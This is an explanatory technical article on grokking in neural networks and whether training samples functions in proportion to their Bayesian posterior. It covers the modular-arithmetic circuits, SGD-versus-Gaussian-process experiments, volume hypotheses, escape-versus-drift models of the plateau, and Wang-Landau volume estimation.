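# Grokking as evidence on whether neural network training samples from a Bayesian posterior

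## What is grokking, and what does it mean to say that training samples from a posterior?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks in which a network fits its training data early, fails on other data for a long time, and then learns to answer that other data correctly. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers on a fixed set of examples are from the right ones. A network generalizes when it also does well on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Usually, a network starts to generalize around the same time as it fits its training data.

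Grokking bears on a theory of why neural networks generalize. According to this theory, training finds each function that fits the data about as often as you would find it by drawing parameters at random and keeping the first draw that fits. Drawing parameters this way is sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Whether the delay in grokking is compatible with the theory depends on what happens inside the network during the delay and on exactly what the theory predicts.

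### One run

In the run that made grokking known, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022, *Grokking*) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around after 96, as a clock wraps around after 12. In this arithmetic, x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Since y cannot be zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems. They trained the network on a random half of these and held out the rest. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

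Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level and barely improved before step 100,000. The period between fitting and generalizing is the plateau. Accuracy was flat for most of it, but held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. For this run, Power and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, without weight decay (shrinking all weights a little at every step), although most of their other experiments included it.

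The length of the plateau depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues tested this on a related task, composing permutations of five objects. When they trained on around 25 to 30 percent of the data, removing one percent of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. On one cubic polynomial, the network never generalized within the step limit, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

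Later researchers found the delay in many other tasks and models, and also learned to remove it. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) observed it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) trained over a thousand small models on a toy task and found that the delay appeared under some settings but not others. A theory of training therefore has to allow for the delay without implying that it always occurs.

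### The memorizing computation and the circuit that replaces it

Researchers understand networks' internals best for modular addition, which is closely related to the division task. A modulus p gives p² possible pairs of numbers to add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a lookup table, which can store each training answer separately, with the rule of addition, a single operation shared by all the answers. Both fit the training data, but only the rule gives answers for the remaining pairs. A memorizing solution consists of parameters that fit the training data but do poorly on held-out data, and a generalizing solution consists of parameters that do well on both.

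Actual memorizing networks have more structure than a lookup table. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on three quarters of the sums modulo 23. Once it had memorized the training set, it also correctly answered the mirror image of every training pair (3 + 8 after seeing 8 + 3), because its design treats the two inputs alike. It got pairs wrong when neither order was in the training set. Early in training, its held-out accuracy fell from about 5 percent, roughly chance for 23 possible answers, to zero, as the network fit pairs that appeared in both orders at the expense of pairs that appeared in only one. The paper also decomposes each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies. In the memorizing network, all the frequencies in a neuron were growing at different speeds,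 which the paper calls a perturbed Fourier solution. The components of the later solution were already present among them.

The generalizing solution keeps only a few of these waves. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered this solution in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the sums modulo 113. The network first turns each input number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency. It then combines the points for a and b using the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, which amounts to adding two angles. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113.

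A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Interventions on the network support this reading, as do the fitted curves. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the network's output at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the ten internal directions that carry the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

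Knowing the final circuit let them look for it earlier in training, with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss of a network that keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on training data after the removal of the key frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit even for examples it had memorized. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here also one step.)

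| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall together; the key frequencies do no work | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrink sharply and the memorizing components disappear | Drops suddenly |

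So the circuit forms during the plateau, well before held-out accuracy jumps. The jump comes when the remains of the memorizing solution stop interfering with the circuit. Pearce and colleagues saw the same thing on a simpler task, where the answer depends on the first three digits of a string of thirty. Most of the weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and the sudden improvement came when the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits decayed.

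Nanda and colleagues report steady progress toward the circuit during the plateau. This rules out a suggestion they mention, made by Beren Millidge in 2022, that training wanders at random among parameters that fit the training data until it reaches a generalizing solution. The measures require the final frequencies, so nobody can compute them before the network has generalized, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, describes such measures as retroactive for this reason, but still gives gradual growth during the plateau as the standing account.

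Later work revised the description of the circuit. Researchers had distinguished two designs for modular addition, "clocks" and "pizzas", and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the distinction to whether the transformer learns its attention pattern or has a constant one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both designs carry out the same abstract procedure despite their low-level differences. The procedure is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors. The frequencies vary from one training run to the next. Very many settings of the weights therefore produce the same table of sums, and the Bayesian theory starts from this fact.

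### From parameters to a posterior

The theory distinguishes parameters from functions. Parameters are the numbers inside the network. A function here is the complete list of the network's outputs on some fixed set of inputs. Each setting of the parameters produces exactly one function, but an enormous number of settings usually produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) builds its argument on this many-to-one relation.

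Suppose a network's parameters are drawn at random, for instance each weight from a bell curve, as programmers do when they initialize a network. The prior mass of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that the resulting network computes f. It is the share of parameter space in which the network computes f, with more probable regions counting for more. Prior mass depends on the architecture and the distribution of the random draw, but not on the training data.

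Valle Pérez and colleagues measured prior mass directly in a network small enough to allow it, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input patterns, and so 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. In up to ten billion random draws, some functions turned up repeatedly, which would not happen if all functions were equally probable. The probability of the function at rank r followed the curve 1/(r ln N), with N = 2^128 and no fitted parameters. On this curve, the most common function takes about 1 percent of all draws, and the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude, but the observed part is also extremely lopsided.

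The common functions were also the simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this from a general result about random inputs to simple mappings, which bounds the prior mass:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend only on the mapping. Each extra bit of description lowers the bound by a constant factor. A uniform distribution would also satisfy the bound, so the bound alone does not prove that a network favours simple functions. It limits the form such a bias could take, and the evidence that the bias exists comes from the sampling. The bias helps only when the target function is simple. The same small network generalized badly when Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on complex, random-looking targets.

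The strength of the bias also varies between networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a follow-up from the same line of research, varied the spread of the random weights. A large spread pushes certain deep networks into a chaotic regime, where complex functions have more prior probability, and generalization on simple targets got worse there. This is a useful check because, under the theory, changing the prior should change what training finds.

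Data enter through the likelihood, the probability of the observed training labels if f is the true function. With labels free of noise the likelihood is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a training set S and any function that fits it,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior mass of all the functions that fit. For every other function the result is zero. This is the posterior. Data can eliminate functions, but among the survivors the odds remain exactly what they were in the prior. Suppose that only two functions fit, with prior masses of one in a million and one in a billion. The posterior then gives the first a probability of 99.9 percent, whatever the two functions say about new inputs. A memorizing solution and a generalizing solution both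 have likelihood 1 once the network has fitted its training set, so on this definition nothing but prior mass can separate the functions they compute.

A softer version of the posterior applies when training lowers a loss L without requiring a perfect fit. It assigns each parameter setting θ a density proportional to ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density of the random draw. In either version, a typical sample from the posterior can look quite different from its peak, the point of highest density. Optimizers move toward low points of the loss, so a network can end up near the peak without behaving like a sample.

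Rejection sampling draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training set, discarding every draw that doesn't fit. The accepted draws follow the posterior exactly, without gradients or training, but each one takes 1/P(S) attempts on average. That is about a million in the example with two functions. For half of the division table modulo 97, the number would have more than 9,000 digits if all functions had equal prior mass. A bias toward simple functions makes the true number smaller, but it may still be too large to reach. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that experiments with this "guess and check" method had gone no further than 32 training examples with two classes.

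Prior-weighted sampling is the claim that ordinary training finds each fitting function with a probability close to its posterior probability, even though training works very differently from posterior sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a similar claim to turn their prior into a guarantee about trained networks, so they informally assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". SGD is the standard training method, which estimates the downhill direction of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Prior-weighted sampling concerns how often training finds each function across many runs from fresh random starts. Testing it requires training the same network many times, because each run yields only one function.

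### Counting what SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They fixed a training set and a small test set, usually of 100 examples with two possible labels each, and defined a function as the string of labels a trained network gave on the test set. Even this coarse definition leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) functions that fit the training data perfectly. In each experiment, they repeatedly trained a network from new random weights, stopped at the first epoch with no training errors, and recorded its string. After 10,000 to 1,000,000 runs, they estimated each string's probability under SGD as the share of runs that ended in it.

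Rejection sampling from the posterior was impractical with training sets of up to 45,000 examples, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation based on very wide networks. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs on any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve, whose correlations can be calculated from the architecture. This is called a Gaussian process, and with squared-error loss there is an exact formula for conditioning it on known labels. They drew a million samples from the resulting posterior, converted each to a string of labels and counted again. Cross-entropy, the more usual loss in classification, has no exact formula, so they added a second approximation called expectation propagation. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the posterior in these experiments is that of an idealized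 version of the networks that SGD trained.

| Dataset | Task | Network | Training / test examples | Mean test error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, odd or even | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% (SGD) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing in two groups | Fully connected and convolutional | 10,000 / 100 | 1.96–2.25% (Adam) |
| IMDb | Film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a network for sequences | 45,000 / 50 | 4.28% (Adam) |
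| Ionosphere | Measurements with 34 features | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 | 301 / 50 | 4.59% (Adam) |

The match was closest on MNIST with squared error. The same few tens of functions, out of 10^30, accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. For the frequent functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that an average function has a probability of 10^−30. SGD and the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common, which carried 97.7 percent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 percent under the posterior. The average errors were also close, at 1.88 and 1.61 percent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias toward good functions is mostly present before training begins, and that SGD adds second-order corrections.

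This evidence covers only the most probable functions. A function that turns up less than once in a million runs is too rare to measure, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD also finds bad functions about as rarely as their posterior probabilities imply.

Mingard and colleagues report several deviations. Changing the batch size from 32 to 512, with Adam and cross-entropy, raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, though raising the learning rate fourfold undid part of the increase. Four variants of SGD fell into two pairs with noticeably different distributions. With cross-entropy, the correlation stayed strong but the probabilities deviated from equality, possibly because of expectation propagation. They also tried the neural tangent kernel, a formula for gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The functions it found accounted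 for only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability. They were still investigating why it missed the others, and suggested that the infinitely small steps may be the cause.

The agreement between SGD and the posterior was weakest, and largely broke down, when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the MNIST training labels. Average error was then 13.4 percent under SGD and 5.8 percent under the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods carried 99.3 percent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 percent of the probability under SGD, so most SGD runs ended at functions with little posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a flatter posterior. When the functions that fit the data differ less in prior mass, other influences on the optimizer have a more visible effect. This experiment is the closest in the paper to the conditions of a grokking plateau, because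 random labels follow no rule and a network can fit them only by memorizing.

### What later work changed

Few researchers would now defend the literal claim that training samples from a posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states it as the strong version of the "volume hypothesis", the idea that networks generalize because good solutions fill more of parameter space, and calls it "likely false for real-world neural networks". Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of gradient descent with deliberately added noise, samples the posterior in principle, but its mixing time, the time it takes for its samples to stop depending on the starting point, is unrealistically long. Ordinary SGD has the same problem and also departs from the posterior at small scales. The paper retains a looser condition, that the optimizer should choose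 among low-loss parameters reasonably fairly relative to the prior.

Pakman and colleagues tested finite networks without the Gaussian shortcut. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. On MNIST with all ten digits and 30 training examples, a typical fitting network in their base architecture reached 28.5 percent test accuracy, compared with 58.7 percent for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 examples, the accuracies were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data. This holds for the gap in percentage points, but the ratio of the typical fitting network's error rate to the trained network's rose from 1.7 to 2.2 in this case.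 On Fashion-MNIST, with the same architecture, it fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

This makes the earlier result conditional on plenty of data but does not overturn it, because Mingard and colleagues mostly used 10,000 examples or more. They also found that the match improved as they went from 1,000 examples to 20,000. Grokking, however, is most pronounced when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalize.

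None of these image, text and measurement tasks had a long plateau. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs when the network first fitted its training data, and by then the networks trained on clean data already answered at least 95 percent of test examples correctly, on average. On division modulo 97, the same rule would have stopped training before step 1,000, with held-out accuracy still near chance. Mingard and colleagues continued some MNIST runs for 64 epochs after the fit and saw a similar match, but those networks had little room to improve.

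According to arguments from physics, a noisy training process that runs long enough settles into a stationary distribution that may resemble the posterior. Because their stopping rule kept runs short, Mingard and colleagues doubted that these arguments applied. They preferred an analogy from evolutionary biology, the "arrival of the frequent", in which a search tends to find first whatever occupies the most space. By this account, the first fitting function that training reaches should have a high posterior probability. In the run by Power and colleagues, the first fitting function was one that memorized the training data.

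## Does memorizing first contradict prior-weighted sampling?

A commenter on *Alignment Newsletter #159* (August 2021), an issue of an AI safety research digest that summarized the first grokking results, raised an early version of the objection. If the generalizing circuit is simpler than the memorizing one, rejection sampling should find it first, but real networks memorize first. If it isn't simpler, rejection sampling might eventually find it but would go straight back to memorizing, whereas networks that have grokked rarely go back.

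The commenter also suggested a way to reconcile memorizing first with prior-weighted sampling. In small networks, SGD might wander a good deal, and complex circuits might attract it from a wider area than simple ones, until a random jump takes it to the simpler circuit, where it stays. Someone replied that grokking might not be a fair test, since Mingard and colleagues had claimed only approximate agreement. Grokking tasks are also unusual in that roughly one answer generalizes well and has a far higher prior than any other, so results on handwritten digits may not carry over to them.

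The reply is right about the evidence, but accepting it in effect means giving up the theory on tasks where grokking occurs. If one answer dominates the posterior, nearly every posterior sample is that answer, so the first function training finds that fits the data should be that answer too.

The dilemma needs some restating, because each accepted draw in rejection sampling is independent of the last, so the sampler has no position to return to. If generalizing functions have posterior probability g, every accepted draw, early or late, generalizes with probability g. In a setting that groks reliably, the share of networks that generalize is close to zero just after they fit the data and close to one much later, so no single value of g matches both. This argument assumes a fixed standard for fitting the data. Training loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100 percent, and a stricter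 standard would define a different posterior.

### One rule against many tables

"Simpler" compares one circuit with another, but how often a sampler picks each class depends on the class's total mass. Addition modulo 67 has 4,489 input pairs. If 2,245 of them are held out, a function that fits the training pairs can give any of 67 answers to each held-out pair. So 67^2,245 functions, or about 10^4,100, fit the training pairs, and only one of them is addition.

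To hold more than half of the posterior, addition must outweigh all its competitors combined. If the average competitor had only 10^−1,000 times the prior mass of addition, the competitors together would still outweigh it by a factor of about 10^3,100. The reply calls the alternatives "orders of magnitude less likely", but they would have to be about 4,100 orders of magnitude less likely on average.

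About 10^93 of the functions that fit the training data get at least 99 percent of the held-out pairs right. Even if we count all of these as generalizing, they are still a negligible fraction of the total number of fitting functions.

A bias toward simple functions counteracts these numbers, but how much depends on its strength. In the bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues, each extra bit of description multiplies the maximum prior mass of a function by 2^−a, while roughly doubling the number of functions that can be described. At a = 1 the two effects cancel, and the bound does not determine which class has more prior mass. A random table of held-out answers takes about 13,600 bits to describe, so even a small departure from a = 1 would compound into an enormous factor.

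The number of functions that fit the training data also depends on the architecture. If a network that treats its two inputs alike, such as the one He and colleagues studied, trains on a random half of the table modulo 67, only about 586 answers remain free. About 10^1,070 functions then fit, some 3,000 orders of magnitude fewer than without the symmetry. Determining which class has more mass therefore requires measuring volume, not just counting functions.

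Addition could thus be the simplest function that fits the training data even if a posterior sample would almost always memorize. So the simplest function need not be the one found first. But the dilemma remains when stated in terms of posterior mass. If generalizing functions have most of the mass, it is unexpected that the network memorizes first. If memorizing functions have most of it, memorizing first is expected, but it is unexpected that the network later generalizes and keeps doing so.

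Staying is the weaker evidence of the two. As training loss approaches zero, the gradients on individual examples become very small, and so does the noise from choosing examples at random. A network may then stay where it is because little is moving it, regardless of how much volume lies elsewhere. Weight decay could also hold it in place.

### When is the match supposed to hold?

Grokking has different consequences for three possible meanings of prior-weighted sampling: that training samples the posterior at every moment after fitting the data, that it samples fairly only between basins, or that it samples the posterior only at the end of a very long run.

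The plateau refutes the claim that training samples from the posterior at every moment. This claim corresponds to the strong volume hypothesis, which doesn't depend on training time. Refuting it doesn't require measuring volume, because a fixed distribution cannot consist mostly of memorizing networks at one step and mostly of generalizing networks at another. But the plateau alone doesn't show whether the memorizing or the generalizing state departs from the posterior.

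*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* endorses a weaker claim, the basin volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the chance that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of the neighbourhood around it, but the distribution inside the region may differ from the posterior. A basin is the whole region of parameter space from which training leads to a given low-loss region. The random starting weights select basins in proportion to their prior measure, and the optimizer then determines where within the basin training ends.

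Whether grokking contradicts this claim depends on whether the memorizing and generalizing solutions lie in different basins. If they do, and the generalizing basin is larger, networks should not nearly always end up in the memorizing one. But if weight decay or a small remaining gradient can move a network from one solution to the other without crossing a barrier, both lie in the same basin, and the hypothesis makes no prediction about which comes first.

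In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a discussion informed by experiments on modular addition, Kaarel and Dmitry consider it plausible that memorizing solutions are not strictly basins once the loss includes a penalty on large weights. On their account, memorizing one of n training examples lowers the loss by an amount of order 1/n, and this small dip need not be a local minimum. The steady progress that Nanda and colleagues measured during the plateau is also consistent with a path that has no barrier. They trained their network with weight decay, so this evidence concerns the loss with the penalty included.

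The plateau does not contradict the end-state claim, because a process can have the posterior as its stationary distribution and still spend a long time in regions unrepresentative of it. But the claim then applies only to networks trained for longer than the mixing time, which for the original run would be something like a million steps or more. The short runs of Mingard and colleagues therefore cannot support the claim.

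### A sampler that starts in the wrong place

A process that samples the posterior in the long run can still memorize first, as a two-state model shows. Suppose every network is either memorizing or generalizing, and the generalizing state has 1,000 times the volume of the memorizing state. Suppose also that 99 percent of runs start in the memorizing state, and that a memorizing network switches to generalizing with probability k = 10^−5 at each step.

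The rate of return, k′, follows from the assumption that the process eventually samples by volume. In the long run, 1 in 1,001 networks is then memorizing and the other 1,000 are generalizing. Detailed balance is the condition that, once this distribution holds, equally many networks cross in each direction at every step:

(1/1,001) × k = (1,000/1,001) × k′

This gives k′ = k/1,000 = 10^−8. If g(t) is the share of networks generalizing after t steps, it rises through escapes and falls through returns:

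dg/dt = k(1 − g) − k′g

The solution is an exponential approach to the long-run share of 0.999 from the starting share of 0.01:

g(t) = 0.999 − 0.989 × e^(−(k + k′)t)

| Steps | Share of networks generalizing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

In the model, a memorizing network takes 100,000 steps on average to switch to generalizing, and a generalizing network takes 100 million to switch back. A network that has grokked therefore has about a 1 percent chance of returning to memorization within the next million steps. So a sampler can reach the larger class second and still tend to stay there, which the dilemma assumed was impossible. This can happen because each network's state depends on its previous state, whereas draws in rejection sampling are independent.

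This result depends on the model's assumption that 99 percent of runs start out memorizing. Sampling in proportion to volume would put only 0.1 percent of them there, so the starting distribution overstates memorization by a factor of nearly 1,000. The plateau comes entirely from this excess, which the model does not explain.

Kaarel and Dmitry propose that networks memorize first because memorizing circuits are smaller. Memorizing one example takes roughly one adjustable weight, so a network can learn such a circuit quickly. A generalizing circuit needs many weights to be coordinated before it helps much, so it contributes less to the gradient early in training and reduces the loss more efficiently only once it has grown. This is plausible, but it means that ease of learning determines where training goes, rather than volume in parameter space. If generalizing solutions really do fill more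 of that space, the "arrival of the frequent" would then fail as an explanation on these tasks.

The model's curve also gives very little information about volume, because raising the ratio from 1,000 to a million changes no entry in the table by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The timing of grokking depends almost entirely on the escape rate, and the ratio mainly affects how often networks revert. If the memorizing state had the larger volume by the same factor, and the escape rate were the same, a generalizing network would revert after about 100 steps on average. Lasting generalization is therefore evidence against that case, but only if the training process obeys detailed balance and stays noisy, and ordinary SGD guarantees neither.

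Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, develops the same idea using the physics of diffusion. Kozyrev models training as gradient descent with added random noise, so the stationary distribution is proportional to e^(−f/θ), where f is the training loss and the temperature θ sets the strength of the noise. In a large network, the parameters with zero training loss form a connected surface with narrow ravines and wide valleys. The network first descends to this surface, then wanders along it at random and eventually reaches a wide valley, where Kozyrev expects the generalizing solution to lie. It tends to stay there because the wide valleys contain most of the surface's volume.

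Kozyrev predicts from this picture that distance grows in proportion to the number of steps during descent, but only to its square root during a random walk. If both phases cover similar distances, the time to grok should be the square of the time to memorize, which matches the original run's 1,000 steps to memorize and 1,000,000 to generalize. The match depends on using one step as the unit of time. Counted in blocks of ten steps, the same run took 100 blocks to memorize and 100,000 to generalize, but 100 squared is only 10,000. The rule also fails for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which memorized by about step 1,400 and had finished generalizing by step 14,000, when the rule predicts nearly two million steps.

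The other prediction has better support. The rate of escape from a region is proportional to e^(−(F₁ − F₀)/θ), where F₀ is the free energy (loss minus θ times entropy) of the region and F₁ is that of the passage out of it. Kozyrev assumes that each training example removes the same fraction of the zero-loss surface. More data then lowers the starting region's entropy linearly, which raises F₀ and makes the waiting time fall exponentially. Power and colleagues found that the waiting time rose roughly exponentially as they removed training data. This support is modest because the equal fractions are an assumption and other mechanisms could also produce an exponential.

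### Random escape or steady drift

Many explanations of grokking do not require chance. *Competing Theories of Grokking* (Liu, 2023) reduces the theories to a shared picture in which some force drives the network from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one elsewhere in parameter space. A force and a random escape can produce the same average delay, but the delay should vary by different amounts across runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

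In the two-state model, a network that has waited 200,000 steps is as likely to escape memorization on the next step as one that has waited ten. Waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With a mean of 100,000 steps, a tenth of the runs would grok within about 10,500 steps of memorizing, and another tenth would take more than 230,000. If the networks instead drifted steadily from similar starting points, they would all grok at about the same time.

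*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking times for arithmetic modulo 97 at five learning rates, with five seeds each. The last column below is the spread divided by the mean, assuming the reported spreads are standard deviations.

| Learning rate | Mean grokking time (steps) | Spread | Spread ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 150 | 0.09 |
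| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2,010 | 0.38 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 10,189 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 (4 of 5 seeds grokked) | 100,350 | 18,500 | 0.18 |

A single random escape predicts a ratio near 1. Five exponential waiting times would agree as closely as those in either of the first two rows only about once in 10,000 tries. These times run from the start of training, so they include the time to memorize. Including it could narrow the relative spread, but that does not reconcile the results with random escape. An exponential wait with a standard deviation of 80 steps also has a mean of 80 steps, so it could account for less than a tenth of the 840 steps. Even at a learning rate of 0.0005, such a wait could account for only about 2,000 of the 5,280 steps.

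The same experiment does not fit a simple drift well either. If a network drifted at a speed proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate by a factor of 20 should make it take 20 times as long, but the mean time rose by a factor of about 120. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* attributes part of the discrepancy to seed noise and to the time needed to confirm that a network has grokked. A noise-driven escape would slow down more than proportionally, because a lower learning rate also weakens the noise. Power and colleagues found that adding noise to training shortened the delay, and Dmitry, in the discussion with Kaarel, reports that a higher learning rate favoured generalization even after they adjusted the number of epochs to compensate. So noise may well affect how fast a network crosses, but the narrow spreads are evidence against a single lucky jump. A long series of small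 random steps could still produce them, because independent waits average out. Reducing the ratio of spread to mean to 0.1 would take about 100 successive waits of equal average length, and such a process would look much like drift.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) provides a second check with more seeds. Its experiments train networks on arithmetic modulo 59 while holding the overall size of the weights at a chosen level, and all 16 seeds grok at every level. Each increase of 0.1 in the relative size roughly doubles the delay, and a straight line fits the logarithms of the median delays with an R² of 0.994. If the delays were exponential waiting times, medians of 16 would typically miss such a line by about a third, but a fit this tight allows misses of less than a tenth. The delay evidently has a cause that researchers can set in advance, although this smooth dependence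 doesn't by itself rule out some randomness around it.

The delay can occur without batch noise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) computes every gradient on the full training set, as Nanda and colleagues did, so no random choice of examples can move the network out of a memorizing solution. The starting weights and the data determine the whole training path, apart from rounding errors. The delay in these experiments therefore cannot be the time that a sampler driven by batch noise takes to leave the memorizing solution.

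Wide scatter in grokking times would be harder to interpret than narrow scatter, because runs also differ in their starting weights and often in their training data. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) shows the effect of training data in models simple enough to solve by hand. It uses gradient descent without noise to train a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. In the one-dimensional version, the only parameter is the boundary's position b, which moves smoothly toward a resting point that depends on the average of the training inputs. Training error vanishes once b has passed the last training point, but test error vanishes only when b reaches the empty gap between the two groups. If the resting point lies just inside the gap, b slows down as it nears the gap and the delay becomes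 very long. Different random training sets therefore produce a distribution of grokking times, even though the training itself has no randomness.

Their version in many dimensions splits the distribution in two. The weight along the direction that separates the groups settles quickly, while the others decay slowly toward zero. Some starting weights let the classifier grok during the fast phase, at a time that depends on where it started. For all the others the delay is

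t = (1/2λ) × ln(ε⁴/(ε⁴ − 1)),

where ε is half the distance between the centres of the groups and λ is the rate of the slow decay, which increases with weight decay. The starting weights have dropped out of the formula, so every one of these runs has the same delay. Žunkovič and Ilievski do not expect the exact numbers to hold for real networks, but they do expect the two-part shape to appear in more realistic settings, and they report a qualitative match when they learn a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a local rule.

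Differences between starting points may also explain runs that never grok. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) trained ten seeds of an image network on a task from the physics of magnets and adjusted the grokking delay by scaling the initial weights. Results varied slightly more between seeds when the network was deeper in the grokking regime, and one seed persistently failed to grok. If escape were memoryless, every seed would have the same chance of grokking, so something about that seed's starting point is the likelier cause.

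Published delays often leave out the long waits, which matter most here because they make the spread large if escape is random. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses three to five seeds per setting and reports how many do not grok within the step limit, but it excludes those runs from its averages. With random escape and a limit of twice the mean waiting time, about 14 percent of runs would not grok in time. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) measures ten seeds at each model size but uses the shortest delay to decide where consistent grokking begins. That suits its purpose but gives little information about the spread.

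A cleaner experiment would save one network just after it has memorized its training set and continue training from that point many times, changing only the order of the batches. If escape is random, the remaining times until grokking would still be exponentially distributed, whereas under drift nearly all the copies would grok at about the same time.

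## Do generalizing solutions fill more of parameter space?

Random escape and steady drift both describe how a network leaves the plateau, but neither shows which kind of solution takes up more of parameter space. Several groups have tried to find out by measuring the volume each kind occupies.

### A random walk that avoids its own past

Rejection sampling is too slow for such measurements. Wang-Landau sampling, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count rare states of matter, gets around this. It sorts networks into bins, each covering a narrow range of training and test performance, and gives every bin a penalty that starts at zero. Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts from some network and repeats four steps:

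1. Change a few of the network's parameters at random.
2. Compute the changed network's training and test performance to find its bin.
3. Accept the change if the new bin's penalty is no higher than the old one's. If it is higher by d, accept with probability e^(−d), and otherwise undo the change.
4. Add a small fixed amount to the penalty of the bin where the walk now stands.

The growing penalties push the walk out of bins it has visited often and into rare ones. Each time the walk has visited all bins about equally often, the sampler halves the amount added in step 4 and restarts the visit counts, so the penalties gradually stop changing.

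At that point the bins' relative volumes can be calculated from the penalties. With fixed penalties, the walk spends time in a bin in proportion to V × e^(−penalty), where V is the bin's volume. Visits are equal only if this product is the same for every bin, so each penalty must equal ln V plus a shared constant. If one bin has a million times the volume of another, its penalty is higher by ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. The constant is unknown, so the method gives only ratios of volumes. The logarithm of a volume is called its entropy.

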